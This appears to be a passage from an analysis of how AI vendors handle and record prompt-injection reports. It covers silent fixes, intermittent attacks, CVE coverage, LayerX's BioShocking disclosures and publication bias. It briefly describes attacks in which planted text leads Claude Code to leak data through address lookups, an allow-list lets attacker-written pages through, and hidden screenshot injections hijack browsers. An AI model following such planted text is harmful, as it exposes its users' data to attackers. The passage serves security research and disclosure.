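Some vendors also repair installed software quietly. Cybernews mentions a researcher who accused Anthropic of doing this with two flaws in Claude Code's sandbox. In what appears to be the same dispute, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own team had found and fixed the problem before the report arrived. Both accounts could be true. Quiet repairs also happen outside AI products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular IDE Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration* describes a flaw in a Microsoft preview extension for VS Code that the company fixed silently, without a CVE.

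An attack can also succeed on one run and fail on the next. Forever's attack on Claude Code in a trusted folder worked about half the time. If attempts are independent, a vendor that tried such an attack twice would see it fail both times in about a quarter of cases and might conclude that it did not work. This variation makes a repair hard to confirm. A change to the model can also alter the result without changing the version number on the user's computer.

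When an injection finding does get a CVE, the record tends to describe a faulty check in the software around the model. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* explains how planted text could make the assistant leak data through address lookups, a flaw Anthropic repaired in 11 days. Cybersecurity Help's *OS Command Injection in Claude Code* (2026) attributes the same flaw to a mistake in the list of commands Claude Code treated as safe. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* likewise describes a rule that approved every page on one website, including pages an attacker could write. Neither CVE covers the model's tendency to follow planted text, which remained after the repairs.

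Counting CVEs is therefore a poor way to compare products. An employer that checks its software against CVE lists would find the Gemini panel flaw but not Forever's hijack of Comet, which earned the same bounty. A CVE identifier also doesn't settle whether a report is valid. NVD's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail* marks a reported flaw in Claude Code as "Disputed".

### Six vendors and one account of them

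LayerX disclosed its BioShocking attack to all six vendors whose products the attack had tricked. As Mascellino reports, LayerX said that OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas and that Perplexity closed the report without acting. Anthropic attempted a fix, but LayerX said it failed. Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond.

LayerX is the only source for the claim that just one of the six vendors made a successful repair, and Mascellino's article contains no replies from the vendors. LayerX published no test of OpenAI's fix against reworded versions of the attack, so the fix may stop only the published version. Perplexity might have had a reason for closing the report that LayerX did not accept or pass on. An independent tester could settle some of these questions by running the original page and several variations many times on each product, before and after the claimed repair.

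### Which reports reach the public

Researchers rarely write about failed attempts to break a browser, so the record contains almost no information about products that withstood attack. Roesner and Kohlbrenner are an exception, since they listed both what each browser did and what it did not do.

Many of the researchers also work for companies that sell a remedy, which affects which flaws they look for and how they describe them. Tego AI announced a report the vendor had refused in a press release headlined as the second Claude flaw in a week. An independent researcher whose report is refused may earn nothing from publishing it and move on. Because vendors seldom publicise their refusals, refused reports reach the public mostly when somebody else has a reason to promote them.

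How a flaw appears in the record also depends on how long researchers wait before publishing. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) appeared 20 days after Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity, while Zenity waited more than four months. If Zenity had published after 20 days, Comet's file access would have entered the record as an unrepaired flaw with no vendor response.

A vendor that invites reports will also look worse than one that ignores them. Generous bounties attract researchers, and a working reporting process produces dates, scores and identifiers that journalists can cite. Seven of the 16 rows in the table concern Anthropic, partly because of its refusals and incomplete repairs, but also because it offers several products that researchers want to test and takes reports through HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes. Sigma has no row, and appears in this record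 only once, for not answering LayerX.

Vendors could correct some of this by publishing how many injection reports they receive, how many they decline and why, and how long the accepted ones stay open.
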